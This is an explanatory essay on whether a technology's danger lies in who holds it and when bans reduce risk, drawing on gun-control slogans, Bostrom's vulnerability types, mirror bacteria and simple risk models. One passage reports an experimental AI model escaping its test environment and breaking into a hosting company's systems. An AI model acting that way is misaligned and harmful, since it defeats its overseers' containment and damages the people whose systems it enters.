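# Does the danger of a technology depend on who holds it, and when does a ban make it less likely to be built?

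## The saying "only outlaws will have it" and the two claims behind it

Governments have banned dangerous technologies including alcohol, narcotics, some firearms, chemical weapons and a number of industrial chemicals, with very different results. In 2026, officials and campaigners in the United States are arguing over whether to ban some kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). A recurring objection to such bans is that law-abiding people will obey them and others will not, so the technology will end up with exactly those who should not have it. Americans know it from the gun debate as "If guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns".

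The objection that "only outlaws will have it" combines two claims. The first, about danger, is that a technology does harm because of who holds it, whether that is a person, a firm or a state. The second, about supply, is that people who ignore the law can get the technology whether or not a legal industry exists. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

### History of the saying

The argument is two centuries older than the slogan. In 1764 the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria attacked laws against carrying arms. He wrote that they disarm only people who were not going to commit the crime, because anyone with the courage to break the most sacred laws will hardly respect a minor one. He added that they help assailants, since it takes less courage to attack an unarmed person. Thomas Jefferson copied the passage into his commonplace book, and Monticello, the museum at his former house,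 has had to explain that he did not write it.

The slogan's earliest known appearance in print was on 21 December 1967, in a sportsmen's column in the *Tonawanda News* of New York State. O'Toole (2013) reported it in *Slogan*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. A caller had asked the paper where to buy bumper stickers with the words "When guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have them", so the stickers presumably already existed. Popik, in *When guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns*, lists several more uses from 1968, including a poster against compulsory gun registration in New York State and stickers in San Francisco, where a registration law was new. People were therefore using the slogan early on against measures that were not bans, since registration leaves guns legal.

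In July 1968 an advertisement in the *Sunday Oregonian* printed the slogan directly below another one, "Guns don't kill people—people kill people". Popik's *Guns don't kill people—people kill people* traces that second slogan to a May 1959 newspaper interview with Fred Roff, president of the Colt firearms company. Roff said that guns should go only to people who know how to use them safely, so he was worried about carelessness as much as crime. Together, the two slogans make up most of the argument: people are the source of the danger, and the law will not disarm the dangerous ones.

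The saying was later applied to software. In *Why I Wrote PGP* (1991, updated 1999), Zimmermann defended his free encryption program with the line "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy". The saying reached AI in the summer of 2026, during a dispute over open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese ones. On 24 July, well over a hundred firms responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter does not use the slogan, but it similarly argues that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers use advanced AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August blog essay by a neutral author, reports the supporters' case as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws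 will have AI". According to the essay, they mean that bad people will get the models regardless and that good people can use them to defend themselves.

### Why the bare sentence proves nothing

Taken literally, the slogan gives no reason to oppose any ban. If the law forbids possessing a thing, anyone who still has it is breaking the law, and "outlaw" just means such a person. *If this bumper sticker were outlawed, would only outlaws own it?*, a 1985 column in the Christian Science Monitor, applies the slogan to murder. If murder is outlawed, only outlaws will be murderers, but that is no reason to legalise murder. Horn (2013), in *Slogan*, does the same with car theft.

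*"If guns are outlawed..." remark hardly a fallacy* (2023), from the gun-rights news site Bearing Arms, defends the slogan against a critic who calls it a truism and says no serious politician proposes to ban guns anyway. The article replies that a ban on assault weapons is a gun ban, and that after it only outlaws would have AR-15 rifles. That is a fair answer to the point about politicians, but the slogan is still a truism when applied to AR-15s.

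The saying is not strictly true, because the police would keep their guns, as the *Monitor* column points out. Most bans exempt somebody, usually the state.

The slogan is persuasive because "outlaw" has two meanings. It can mean anyone who breaks the ban, including a farmer who leaves his grandfather's rifle in the attic, or it can mean a bandit. It is clearer to define the words by behaviour alone. A lawful holder would give the technology up under a ban, and an outlaw holder would keep it or seek it. Neither definition depends on good or bad intentions. A lawful holder can carelessly leave a loaded pistol where a child will find it, and the farmer may never hurt anyone.

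### The argument in full

With those definitions, the argument that people have in mind when they use the slogan goes roughly like this:

1. Under a ban, lawful holders give the technology up and outlaw holders do not. (True by definition.)
2. In lawful hands the technology is harmless or protective, so the danger lies in bad holders, and these are outlaws. (Premise one.)
3. So when lawful holders give the technology up, the danger does not fall, and if the technology was protecting people, the danger rises. (From 1 and 2.)
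4. The ban leaves the outlaws' supply untouched. (Premise two.)
5. So outlaws can do at least as much harm as before. (From 1 and 4.)
6. So the ban does not reduce the danger and may increase it. (From 3 and 5.)

The slogan states only step 1, and the argument depends on steps 2 and 4. If lawful holders cause some of the danger, step 3 fails, and the ban removes that part of the danger even if all outlaws keep their supply. If outlaws depend on the legal industry, step 5 fails, and the ban disarms some of them even if lawful holders never hurt anyone. Neither failure shows that a ban would be a good idea, because the protection lost might still outweigh the danger removed.

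Premise one has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, the technology is merely harmless in lawful hands, so banning lawful holders is pointless and takes away whatever use they had of it. In the stronger version, the technology is protective in lawful hands, so the ban does damage. Beccaria and the open letter both rely on the stronger version, and Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* gives a recent example of it. In July 2026 an experimental model from the AI company OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts open models. Hugging Face, a lawful holder, defended itself by investigating with a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, because the commercially hosted models had blocked the work. But the intruding model also belonged to a lawful company, which is awkward for premise one.

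The stronger version also holds only if the defender gains more from the technology than the attacker does. Anthropic, an AI developer that did not sign the letter, doubts that this is true in biology, because a capable enough model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while the defence would take years to put in place.

In *Gun Control* (2000), the philosopher Hugh LaFollette gives a different argument against premise one. He grants that guns are objects and that objects do no evil, but imagines a National Nuclear Weapons Association with the motto "tactical nuclear weapons don't kill people, people do". The motto is true in the same sense, but ludicrous. He argues that some objects are "inherently dangerous", meaning we can predict from their nature or design that they will cause harm, without first collecting statistics. He counts guns among them but not cars, which also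 kill many people, because engineers redesign cars to make them less harmful and guns to make them more so.

This is a good reason to regulate guns, but it does not quite refute premise one. A rifle designed to kill can sit in a careful owner's cabinet for fifty years without hurting anyone. Refuting the premise would require finding harm that lawful holders actually cause. That harm could come from carelessness or from intrinsic risk, meaning a chance of catastrophe that remains even when the holder is well-meaning and careful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's types of vulnerability are partly an attempt to sort such cases.

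Premise two is about whether outlaws could still get the technology after a ban, which is easy to confuse with whether they would obey the ban. Beccaria thought arms laws fail because criminals are willing to break them. No doubt they are, but a person willing to break a law may still have no way of getting the forbidden thing. Whether he can get it depends on the supply of money, inputs, skilled people and knowledge needed to make it. LaFollette calls the slogan "silly" for this reason. Criminals in the United States often steal their guns or buy them from people who bought them legally, and by the estimate he cites, thieves take at least half a million guns a year. If the guns outlaws get were first sold in gun shops, closing the shops affects the outlaws' supply too.

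LaFollette notes that the National Rifle Association and most other gun advocates support the law that forbids convicted felons to own guns. That support is in some tension with the slogan. If premise two held without exception, the law would keep no gun from any felon who wanted one, and it would only be useful for punishing those the police caught. People who support the law to keep guns away from felons must think that a prohibition can make a gun at least somewhat harder for a bad holder to get.

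### Four combinations

The two claims are independent, so a technology can satisfy both, only the first, only the second, or neither. The examples of these four cases are everyday ones and leave out guns and AI.

| | A ban would leave the outlaws' supply untouched | A ban would cut the outlaws' supply |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger lies in bad holders** | Kitchen knives. Cooks use them safely, and an attacker can grind an edge on scrap steel. | Spray paint. It is harmless in a workshop, and vandals get their cans from the same shops as everyone else. |
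| **Danger is there in lawful hands too** | Campfires in a dry forest. A careful camper's spark can burn the forest down, and anyone with matches can light one. | Leaded petrol. The lead comes out of the exhaust whoever is driving, and no driver can make the fuel without a refinery. |

(Beccaria thought it obviously absurd to deprive people of fire because it burns. Many places now forbid campfires in a dry summer.)

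Real cases are seldom this clean. Both premises can be partly true, and a technology can move from one cell to another over time. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* illustrates both points. It opposes a proposed ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work), which it presents as a repeat of gun-control logic. Yet it gives up premise one by granting that such an AI "doesn't have to be evil to be a problem", since badly chosen goals would be enough. It also grants that a ban might work for a while, because large data centres are about as hard to hide as a big illegal gun factory. Its remaining argument, about premise two, is a forecast that computing will become so cheap that someone can do the research in a basement. That may well be right, but it concerns how long a ban would last, which the slogan doesn't address.

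### Kinds of ban

"Ban" can mean several kinds of legal prohibition, and the argument fits some much better than others. LaFollette makes a related point about guns, distinguishing between abolishing a class of weapons and restricting who may own them and how owners store and carry them.

A ban on use or possession makes lawful holders stop using the technology or hand it in. The danger this removes directly depends mostly on premise one, whether those holders were causing any. A ban on possession can also limit outlaws' access indirectly if they steal or buy from lawful owners, as with guns. A ban on use alone does not, because the owners keep the technology and outlaws can still get it from them.

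A ban on production, research or investment acts on builders, the people, firms or states that develop or produce the technology. Premise two matters most for these bans. A production ban closes the legal factories, so outlaws must use existing stocks, import the technology or build it themselves. A research ban restricts the knowledge needed to build it, and has to come early because no law can make people forget a published method. An investment ban cuts off funding, and can do so without taking anything from current owners. All three can matter even if every current holder is harmless, because they affect what will exist later and who will be able to make it.

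Anthropic's statement of July 2026 shows how far apart these can be. The company opposed forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open-weight models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This is the outlaw argument, and it is a strong one against a ban on use by lawful firms, since anybody else could go on downloading the models. In the same statement, the company asked the government to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, arguing that China's own production is limited and that it cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Here the company rejects premise two for the builders of the largest models. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in the outcome, as the letter's signatories have in theirs, but its two positions are consistent, because one concerns who may use a finished model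 and the other concerns who can get the inputs for the next one.

### Giving up whole technologies

An older dispute concerns whole fields of technology. In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics threatened humanity, and that people should relinquish the most dangerous work in them. He argued this partly because cost and scarce materials had kept nuclear weapons in the hands of large governments, and he expected no such barrier for the new technologies. The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, had already doubted that anyone could carry out such a plan. He wrote that the coming crisis did not arise "from accidental events or human errors", and he called the danger of technology "intrinsic" rather than blaming bad holders, in a passage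 that LawSnap's *Can We Survive Technology* reproduces. So he rejected something close to premise one and still thought prohibition would fail. His reasons, which the innovation economist Clancy (2024) quotes at length in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, had little to do with outlaws. He thought the branches of science were so intertwined that only an end to all technological progress would be enough, and that useful and harmful techniques lay too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs". He added that attempts to keep military science apart from open science had lasted perhaps five years at a time. Clancy answers that a delay of several years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society.

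## Which dangers depend on the holder and which do not

Von Neumann thought the danger of technology was intrinsic, while according to gun slogans it comes from people. We can tell which view fits a particular technology by imagining it with a different holder and estimating how much the chance of catastrophe changes. When a pistol passes from a robber to a careful target shooter, the chance that it kills someone this year falls almost to zero. Changing the driver of a car that runs on leaded petrol makes no difference to the harm the petrol does.

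### The swap test

Write a holder's yearly risk as *a* + *m*. Here *a* is the intrinsic risk, and *m* is the extra chance of catastrophe that comes from the holder's aims. "Catastrophe" stands for whatever harm a ban would aim to prevent, from one shooting to the collapse of civilisation. (Adding the two parts is an approximation, which works well while both are small.)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a weapon and a power plant each carry a yearly risk of 2 per cent under their present holders. For the weapon, *a* is 0.1 per cent and *m* is 1.9 per cent, so handing it to a well-meaning, careful holder cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent. For the plant, *a* is 1.9 per cent and *m* is 0.1 per cent, so the same change cuts the risk only to 1.9 per cent. Choosing good holders therefore makes sense for the weapon but is nearly useless for the plant. Over fifty years, the chance of a catastrophe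 under the best possible owner would be about 5 per cent for the weapon and 62 per cent for the plant.

The yearly risk also needs a term for carelessness, *c*, which makes it *a* + *c* + *m*. If a laboratory's staff prop open the door of the virus store but have no wish to harm anyone, *m* is zero. The laboratory is still more dangerous than a careful one with the same viruses, and *a* can't explain the difference because it is the same for both.

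Both *c* and *m* depend on the holder, but they call for different remedies. A background check may find someone who wants to spread a disease, but it will usually miss someone who forgets to lock up. Training and inspections help with forgetful people but do little about a malevolent holder, who may be extremely careful. People who say the danger comes from bad holders usually mean *m*. If *c* is large, lawful holders cause some of the danger, and premise one of the outlaw argument is at least partly false.

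One commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligent but unintended harm between "accident" and "misuse". Another, Rohin Shah, notes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing. The dispute is partly about words, but labeling all unintended harm "accident" hides whether a better holder would have prevented it.

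The line between *a* and *c* depends on the standard of care. With unlimited care, almost any intrinsic risk disappears, because a sufficiently careful holder would never use the technology. *a* is more useful if defined as the risk that remains when a competent holder uses the technology with the best care they can sustain for years.

### Firearms and the claim that technology is neutral

The danger of firearms depends mostly on the holder. In careful hands, *a* is close to zero. Nearly all the harm comes from *m*, when somebody means to shoot a person, and from *c*, as when a hunter fires at a noise. This doesn't account for any shootings that armed owners prevent. Suicide doesn't fit the split well, because the holder intends the death but has no malice towards anyone else, and he may have been a careful, law-abiding owner until that week.

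The swap test also assumes that holding a technology doesn't change the holder. Santa Clara University's *Time to re-think a bad slogan* disputes this for guns, arguing that possession compels nobody to kill but can affect a person's habits and emotions. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* compares two experiences. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager was like becoming a superhero, and that he knew he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying it. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, and to him it felt like a heavy broomstick. Two memories can't show how common the effect is, but where it exists, giving a gun to a harmless person makes that person somewhat less harmless, and the swap test understates the risk.

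Pitt's *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014) defends the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" by arguing that technological artefacts do not contain values. Pitt takes a value to be a person's endorsement of a state of affairs, which moves that person to act. His main argument, as Miller reconstructs it, is a challenge to point out the values in an artefact. His example is the overpasses on the Long Island parkways, which the city planner Robert Moses allegedly built so low that buses could not bring Black New Yorkers to the beaches. Pitt imagines looking at the drawings and finding heights and depths, bricks and pavement, but nothing he could identify as racism.

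Miller replies that people often fail to notice the values in an object but can still find them by asking why it is shaped as it is. City benches with high bars between the seats look ordinary, but the bars are there to stop homeless people from sleeping on the benches. He proposes that an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, the function needs certain physical features, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. His gravest example, taken from the philosopher Eric Katz, is the furnaces of the Nazi death camps, which had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and did not keep the ashes of different people apart. Miller acknowledges that historians dispute the story about Moses, so the furnaces are the better case, and they seem to be enough to answer Pitt's challenge.

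But premise one does not follow from Pitt's thesis, which is about where moral value and blame belong. Premise one is about who has to hold a thing for it to do harm. Leaded petrol embodies no malice, and nobody would blame the fuel, yet its danger is intrinsic. Conversely, a sea dike arguably has the value of safety built into it, but a saboteur can still breach it. Miller thinks the dispute matters in practice because building an inherently evil device would be wrong even in an emergency, whereas engineers could weigh a neutral device's good uses against its bad ones. That may be so, but a case for a ban that rests on the size of *a* does not need the device to be evil.

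### Bostrom's four types of vulnerability

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He assumes a world much like the present one, where states cannot stop every individual from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

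Premise one best fits Bostrom's Type 1, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. His example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, so nearly all of the risk is *m*. Yet having better holders would hardly help, because anyone could be a holder. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type 1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent.

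Bostrom reasons that nobody knows in advance how many destructive people it would take. One might be enough, or it might take thousands, and he treats each factor of ten as about equally likely. Suppose that one person in a million belongs to the residual, or about 8,000 people worldwide. That is nearly four factors of ten above one person, and halving it removes only 0.3 of a factor of ten, so the risk falls by about 8 per cent. Screening does more good early on, when only trained staff in a few laboratories can use the technology, and Bostrom thinks the delay could give others time to prepare.

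In Type 2a, a few powerful holders can each cause devastation and have incentives to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which neither side could hide its submarines or detect missile launches, so only the side that struck first would survive. Either government might strike out of fear of the other, without being malevolent. The holder still matters here, and changing the holders' motives is more feasible than in Type 1 because as few as two may need to change. Bostrom says the situation would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. It may not help much if only one state becomes more cautious.

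In Type 2b, a great many holders each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is a climate several times as sensitive to carbon dioxide as the real one, in which ordinary activity would lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming. Replacing one driver with another would make no measurable difference, and making everybody somewhat kinder would make little difference. He also imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income but brings down civilisation if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt enough people. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent to tempt them instead of 1, this would prevent only the disasters in which the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

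In Type 0, a technology carries a hidden risk, and discovering the technology leads by default to accidental devastation, even if no holder has bad intentions. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first nuclear test, in 1945, proved them right. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing. If the atmosphere had been flammable and the physicists of 1942 had made a similar error, responsible people would have ended life on Earth by accident. The danger in such a case is almost purely *a*. Bostrom allows that a more cautious first holder could help, but only if less cautious holders did not quickly follow.

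### Competition between well-meaning holders

Bostrom adds a complication to the story of the first test. Suppose that the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the matter would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the American project would presumably have wished that everyone could wait. They would also have feared that Hitler might not, and they might have gone ahead. Bostrom puts this case under Type 2a, because rivalry would be part of the cause. (He thinks a race to build superintelligence could produce the same situation.)

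*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) uses a classification with a separate category for such cases. Misuse risk comes from people who use a technology unethically, most clearly out of malice. Accident risk comes from systems that behave in unintended ways. Structural risk comes from the way a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, including their incentives. Misuse corresponds roughly to *m*, and accidents to *a* and *c* together. Structural risk has no term in *a* + *c* + *m* because the formula describes one holder at a time.

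They illustrate this with the outbreak of the First World War. On one well-known interpretation, interlocking railway timetables forced European governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, and a series of largely defensive decisions turned into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if this interpretation is right, the trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many such situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk basically the same.

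Harm caused by competition can also look like carelessness. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. This is *c*. More and better engineers might have helped, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe grant, but other engineers in the same job would have felt the same pressure.

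Armed forces have a similar problem with autonomous weapons. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, knew that such systems can fail, but thought the United States might adopt them if its adversaries did and it was at a disadvantage because they were "operating at machine speed". In the notation used here, one holder's *c* depends partly on what the other holders do.

So the result of the test depends on whether it replaces one holder or all of them. Replacing one government in an arms race with a more peaceful one may achieve little, because the new government will still fear its rival. Replacing all of them with governments that trust each other might remove most of the danger. Nobody can arrange that, but a treaty between existing governments can sometimes achieve part of the same effect. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as an example. A law that only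 restricts a weapon to responsible holders does not reduce the danger they pose to each other.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons combine all of these risks. The holder's aims matter. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. As far as anyone knows, only states have ever had one. Nine states have them now, and none has exploded one in war since 1945.

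The same states have had accidents and false alarms. Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. An American Titan II missile exploded, though without a nuclear detonation. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Rivalry directly caused some of the risk. For a time the United States kept nuclear bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground, and this made an accidental or unauthorised attack more likely.

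Control of an arsenal can also pass to different people within days, while the weapons stay the same. During the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point had all three Soviet "nuclear briefcases".

Scholars disagree about how likely nuclear war was during the Cold War. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate by Lundgren, based on near misses, that the superpowers had a less than 50 per cent chance of avoiding it. Spread evenly over the 42 years from the first Soviet bomb to the end of the Cold War, that means a yearly risk of at least 1.6 per cent. President Kennedy believed that the chance of nuclear war from the Cuban missile crisis alone was between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability was low throughout. Near misses can't easily settle the disagreement, because a false alarm that an officer catches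 is evidence both that the system produces false alarms and that people catch them.

If the higher estimates are roughly right, most of that danger came from two governments that were trying to avoid a nuclear war. Keeping the bomb from terrorists was worth doing, but it would not have reduced this part of the risk.

### Mirror bacteria

All known life builds its DNA and RNA from "right-handed" molecules and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. Nobody has made one yet. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024), 38 scientists warned against doing so. Immune systems and natural predators depend heavily on the shapes of molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade many of them. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

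Such a bacterium would be dangerous even in the best laboratory in the world. Human error and equipment failure cause accidents with some regularity, even in high-containment laboratories. Scientists could design the organism so that it cannot live outside, but evolution or a mistake might undo the safeguard. If it escaped and spread, Adamala and colleagues think drugs and other countermeasures would protect only a fraction of what was at risk, because nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems. A careful holder therefore lowers the chance of a disaster without making it negligible, and the disaster would be irreversible. Success would also show other people how to build a version without safeguards. A malevolent or careless holder would be worse, but on this analysis no holder is good enough, because most of the risk comes from the bacterium itself.

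They therefore recommend no exemption for responsible laboratories. They want no one to permit or fund research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, even bacteria with built-in containment. But they propose no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules, which may be useful in medicine and which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. They expect only limited benefits from the bacteria themselves, so there is little to weigh against the danger.

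The warning is more credible because some of its signatories had spent years working towards the technology. Two of them say so in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* and repeat the group's estimate that someone could build such organisms within 10 to 30 years. *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) says that several of the group planned follow-up meetings for 2025 in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to scrutinise the findings and discuss prevention. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Mirror life* reports that leading scientists have called for a pause or moratorium.

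In July 2026 the research organisation RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which aims to prevent its creation "by anyone, anywhere". According to Homeland Security Newswire, which reprinted the main points under the same title, creation by any actor could be a global catastrophe, so governments have to consider everyone who might try, not only their adversaries. Some scientists may go ahead because they reject the warnings or believe they can control the risk, and others may hope for a weapon. RAND's researchers want the United States to work with China and other scientific powers, and they expect that secrecy or a strategy confined to allies would provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. In *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, published the same day, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) note that governments have not yet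 set out policy responses.

The danger of mirror life is uncertain. A Russian-language news report, kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), describes a 2026 warning by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board that self-replicating mirror cells could, in some scenarios, spread among people or in the environment. It also says British scientific advisers pointed out that the reversed structure might help a bacterium evade immune defences but hinder some of the ways bacteria infect ordinary cells. The report adds that it would be too strong to claim such a bacterium would certainly destroy all life, because nobody has observed a mirror organism.

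Adamala and colleagues also call their analysis "necessarily uncertain", and most of them began as sceptics. If infection turns out to be very difficult, *a* could be far smaller than they fear. Building the organism to find out would mean taking the risk they are trying to assess. They suggest studying how the immune system reacts to single mirror molecules, which does not require a living mirror cell. They say compelling evidence of safety would change their recommendation.

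## What happens to total risk when a ban removes only lawful holders

Suppose a government bans possession of a technology and only the lawful holders obey. Total risk then falls if those holders were causing more harm than they prevented, and rises if they were causing less.

### The comparison

Let there be *n* lawful holders, each with a yearly risk of *a*, the intrinsic risk. There are also *k* outlaws, each with a yearly risk of *a* + *m*. (Here *m* is an average, since many outlaws mean no harm.) Lawful possession prevents a share *d* of the outlaws' harm, because it deters them or helps people resist them. If *d* is 0, possession protects nobody, and if *d* is 1, it stops the outlaws completely. After the ban, *k′* outlaws still have the technology. The total yearly risk is:

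- without the ban, *na* + *k*(*a* + *m*)(1 − *d*)
- with the ban, *k′*(*a* + *m*)

Adding small yearly chances like this slightly overstates the total risk. For twenty holders at 1 per cent each, the sum is 20 per cent, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 18 per cent if their accidents are independent. The totals also leave out benefits, so a ban that lowers them could still be a mistake if the technology is very useful.

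If the ban's opponents are right about supply and it disarms no outlaws, then *k′* = *k*. Subtracting the total risk with the ban from the total without it leaves *na* − *k*(*a* + *m*)*d*. The ban helps only if *na*, the harm that lawful holders cause, is greater than *k*(*a* + *m*)*d*, the outlaw harm that they prevent. If *d* is zero, even a ban that every outlaw ignores reduces the risk, as long as lawful holders were causing some of it.

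### Two worked cases

The figures in these two cases are invented. One resembles a weapon and the other a dangerous organism in a laboratory.

| | Weapon | Organism |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful holders, *n* | 100 | 20 |
| Intrinsic risk, *a* | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Outlaws, *k* | 2 | 2 |
| Extra risk from outlaws' aims, *m* | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Share of outlaw harm prevented, *d* | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Total risk without a ban** | 0.0301 | 0.222 |
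| **Total risk with a ban that disarms no outlaw** | 0.0402 | 0.022 |

The hundred lawful owners of the weapon add 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 to the annual risk. The two outlaws would add 2 × 0.0201 = 0.0402 if nobody resisted them, but lawful possession halves this to 0.0201. The total is 0.0301, or about 3 per cent a year. A ban removes the lawful owners' 0.01 but returns the outlaws' share to 0.0402, so the total rises by about a third, and Beccaria's objection to such bans holds for this weapon.

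For the organism, the lawful laboratories contribute 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 to the total risk and the outlaws contribute 2 × 0.011 = 0.022. A ban that leaves only the outlaws cuts the total from 0.222 to 0.022, about a tenth of what it was. The ban would lower the risk even if the lawful laboratories could stop the outlaws completely, because the laboratories would still contribute 0.2 themselves, which is more than the 0.022 that remains after the ban.

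The result for the weapon is much less secure, because it holds only if *d* is above about 0.25 and the ban disarms almost nobody. With *k′* outlaws left, the risk under the ban is 0.0201 × *k′*, which is lower than the 0.0301 without a ban if *k′* is below about 1.5. So the ban reduces the risk if it has slightly better than an even chance of stopping one of the two outlaws. Whether it can do that depends on where outlaws get their money and supplies. With the organism, the ban would increase the risk only if it raised the number of outlaws from 2 to more than 20.

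Outlaws may also be more careless than lawful holders, since they work in hiding and without inspectors. Their yearly risk is then *a* + *c* + *m*. If they would be equally careless without a ban, there is simply more outlaw harm for lawful holders to prevent, and losing that protection costs more. With a *c* of 0.02, the ban on the weapon would have to cut the number of outlaws to below about 1.25 instead of 1.5. (This probably overstates the effect, because an armed neighbour cannot stop a criminal from dropping his own gun.)

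Total risk is higher if the ban makes outlaws careless, for example by driving them into makeshift laboratories. But each outlaw with the organism would have to become about ten times as dangerous before the ban stopped reducing total risk.

### Why one holder can be enough

An average risk can hide a single reckless holder. Suppose 99 laboratories each have a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent and the hundredth has a risk of 10 per cent. The hundredth accounts for about 91 per cent of the total. If that laboratory ignores a ban that closes the other 99, the total falls only from about 11 per cent to 10.

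A holder can also cause a disaster without being reckless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, and each judges the step independently, with some error. A harmful step will still happen if just one member overrates it enough. They imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead, and the average temperature drops by almost 1 degree.

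If each member has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the step to be good, the chance that at least one of *N* members does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If the step's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16 per cent. The chance that somebody takes the harmful step is then about 50 per cent with four members, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with twenty.

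On this model, a ban that left only two of 22 possible actors would cut the chance that someone takes the step from 98 per cent to 29 per cent, provided that the two judged as well as the others. They probably would not, because people who defy a ban are likely to be those who think most highly of what it forbids. The step happens if the most optimistic actor favours it, so if that actor defies the ban, removing everyone else does not change whether it happens. The curse is a good reason to want fewer holders, but also to worry about which ones a ban misses. Bostrom and colleagues point out that national laws can move the problem from individual actors to countries, because the country with the highest opinion of a project is the most likely to allow it.

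The secret of the hydrogen bomb is a real example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep quiet. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Voluntary agreement can sometimes prevent this kind of unilateral action. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines.

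One objection is that mavericks have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is far from clear whether more deference to the group would have improved history, and they mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasises this admission. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The historical record can't include any unilateral act that ended civilisation, so it is a poor guide to that kind of risk.

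### Do armed citizens reduce crime?

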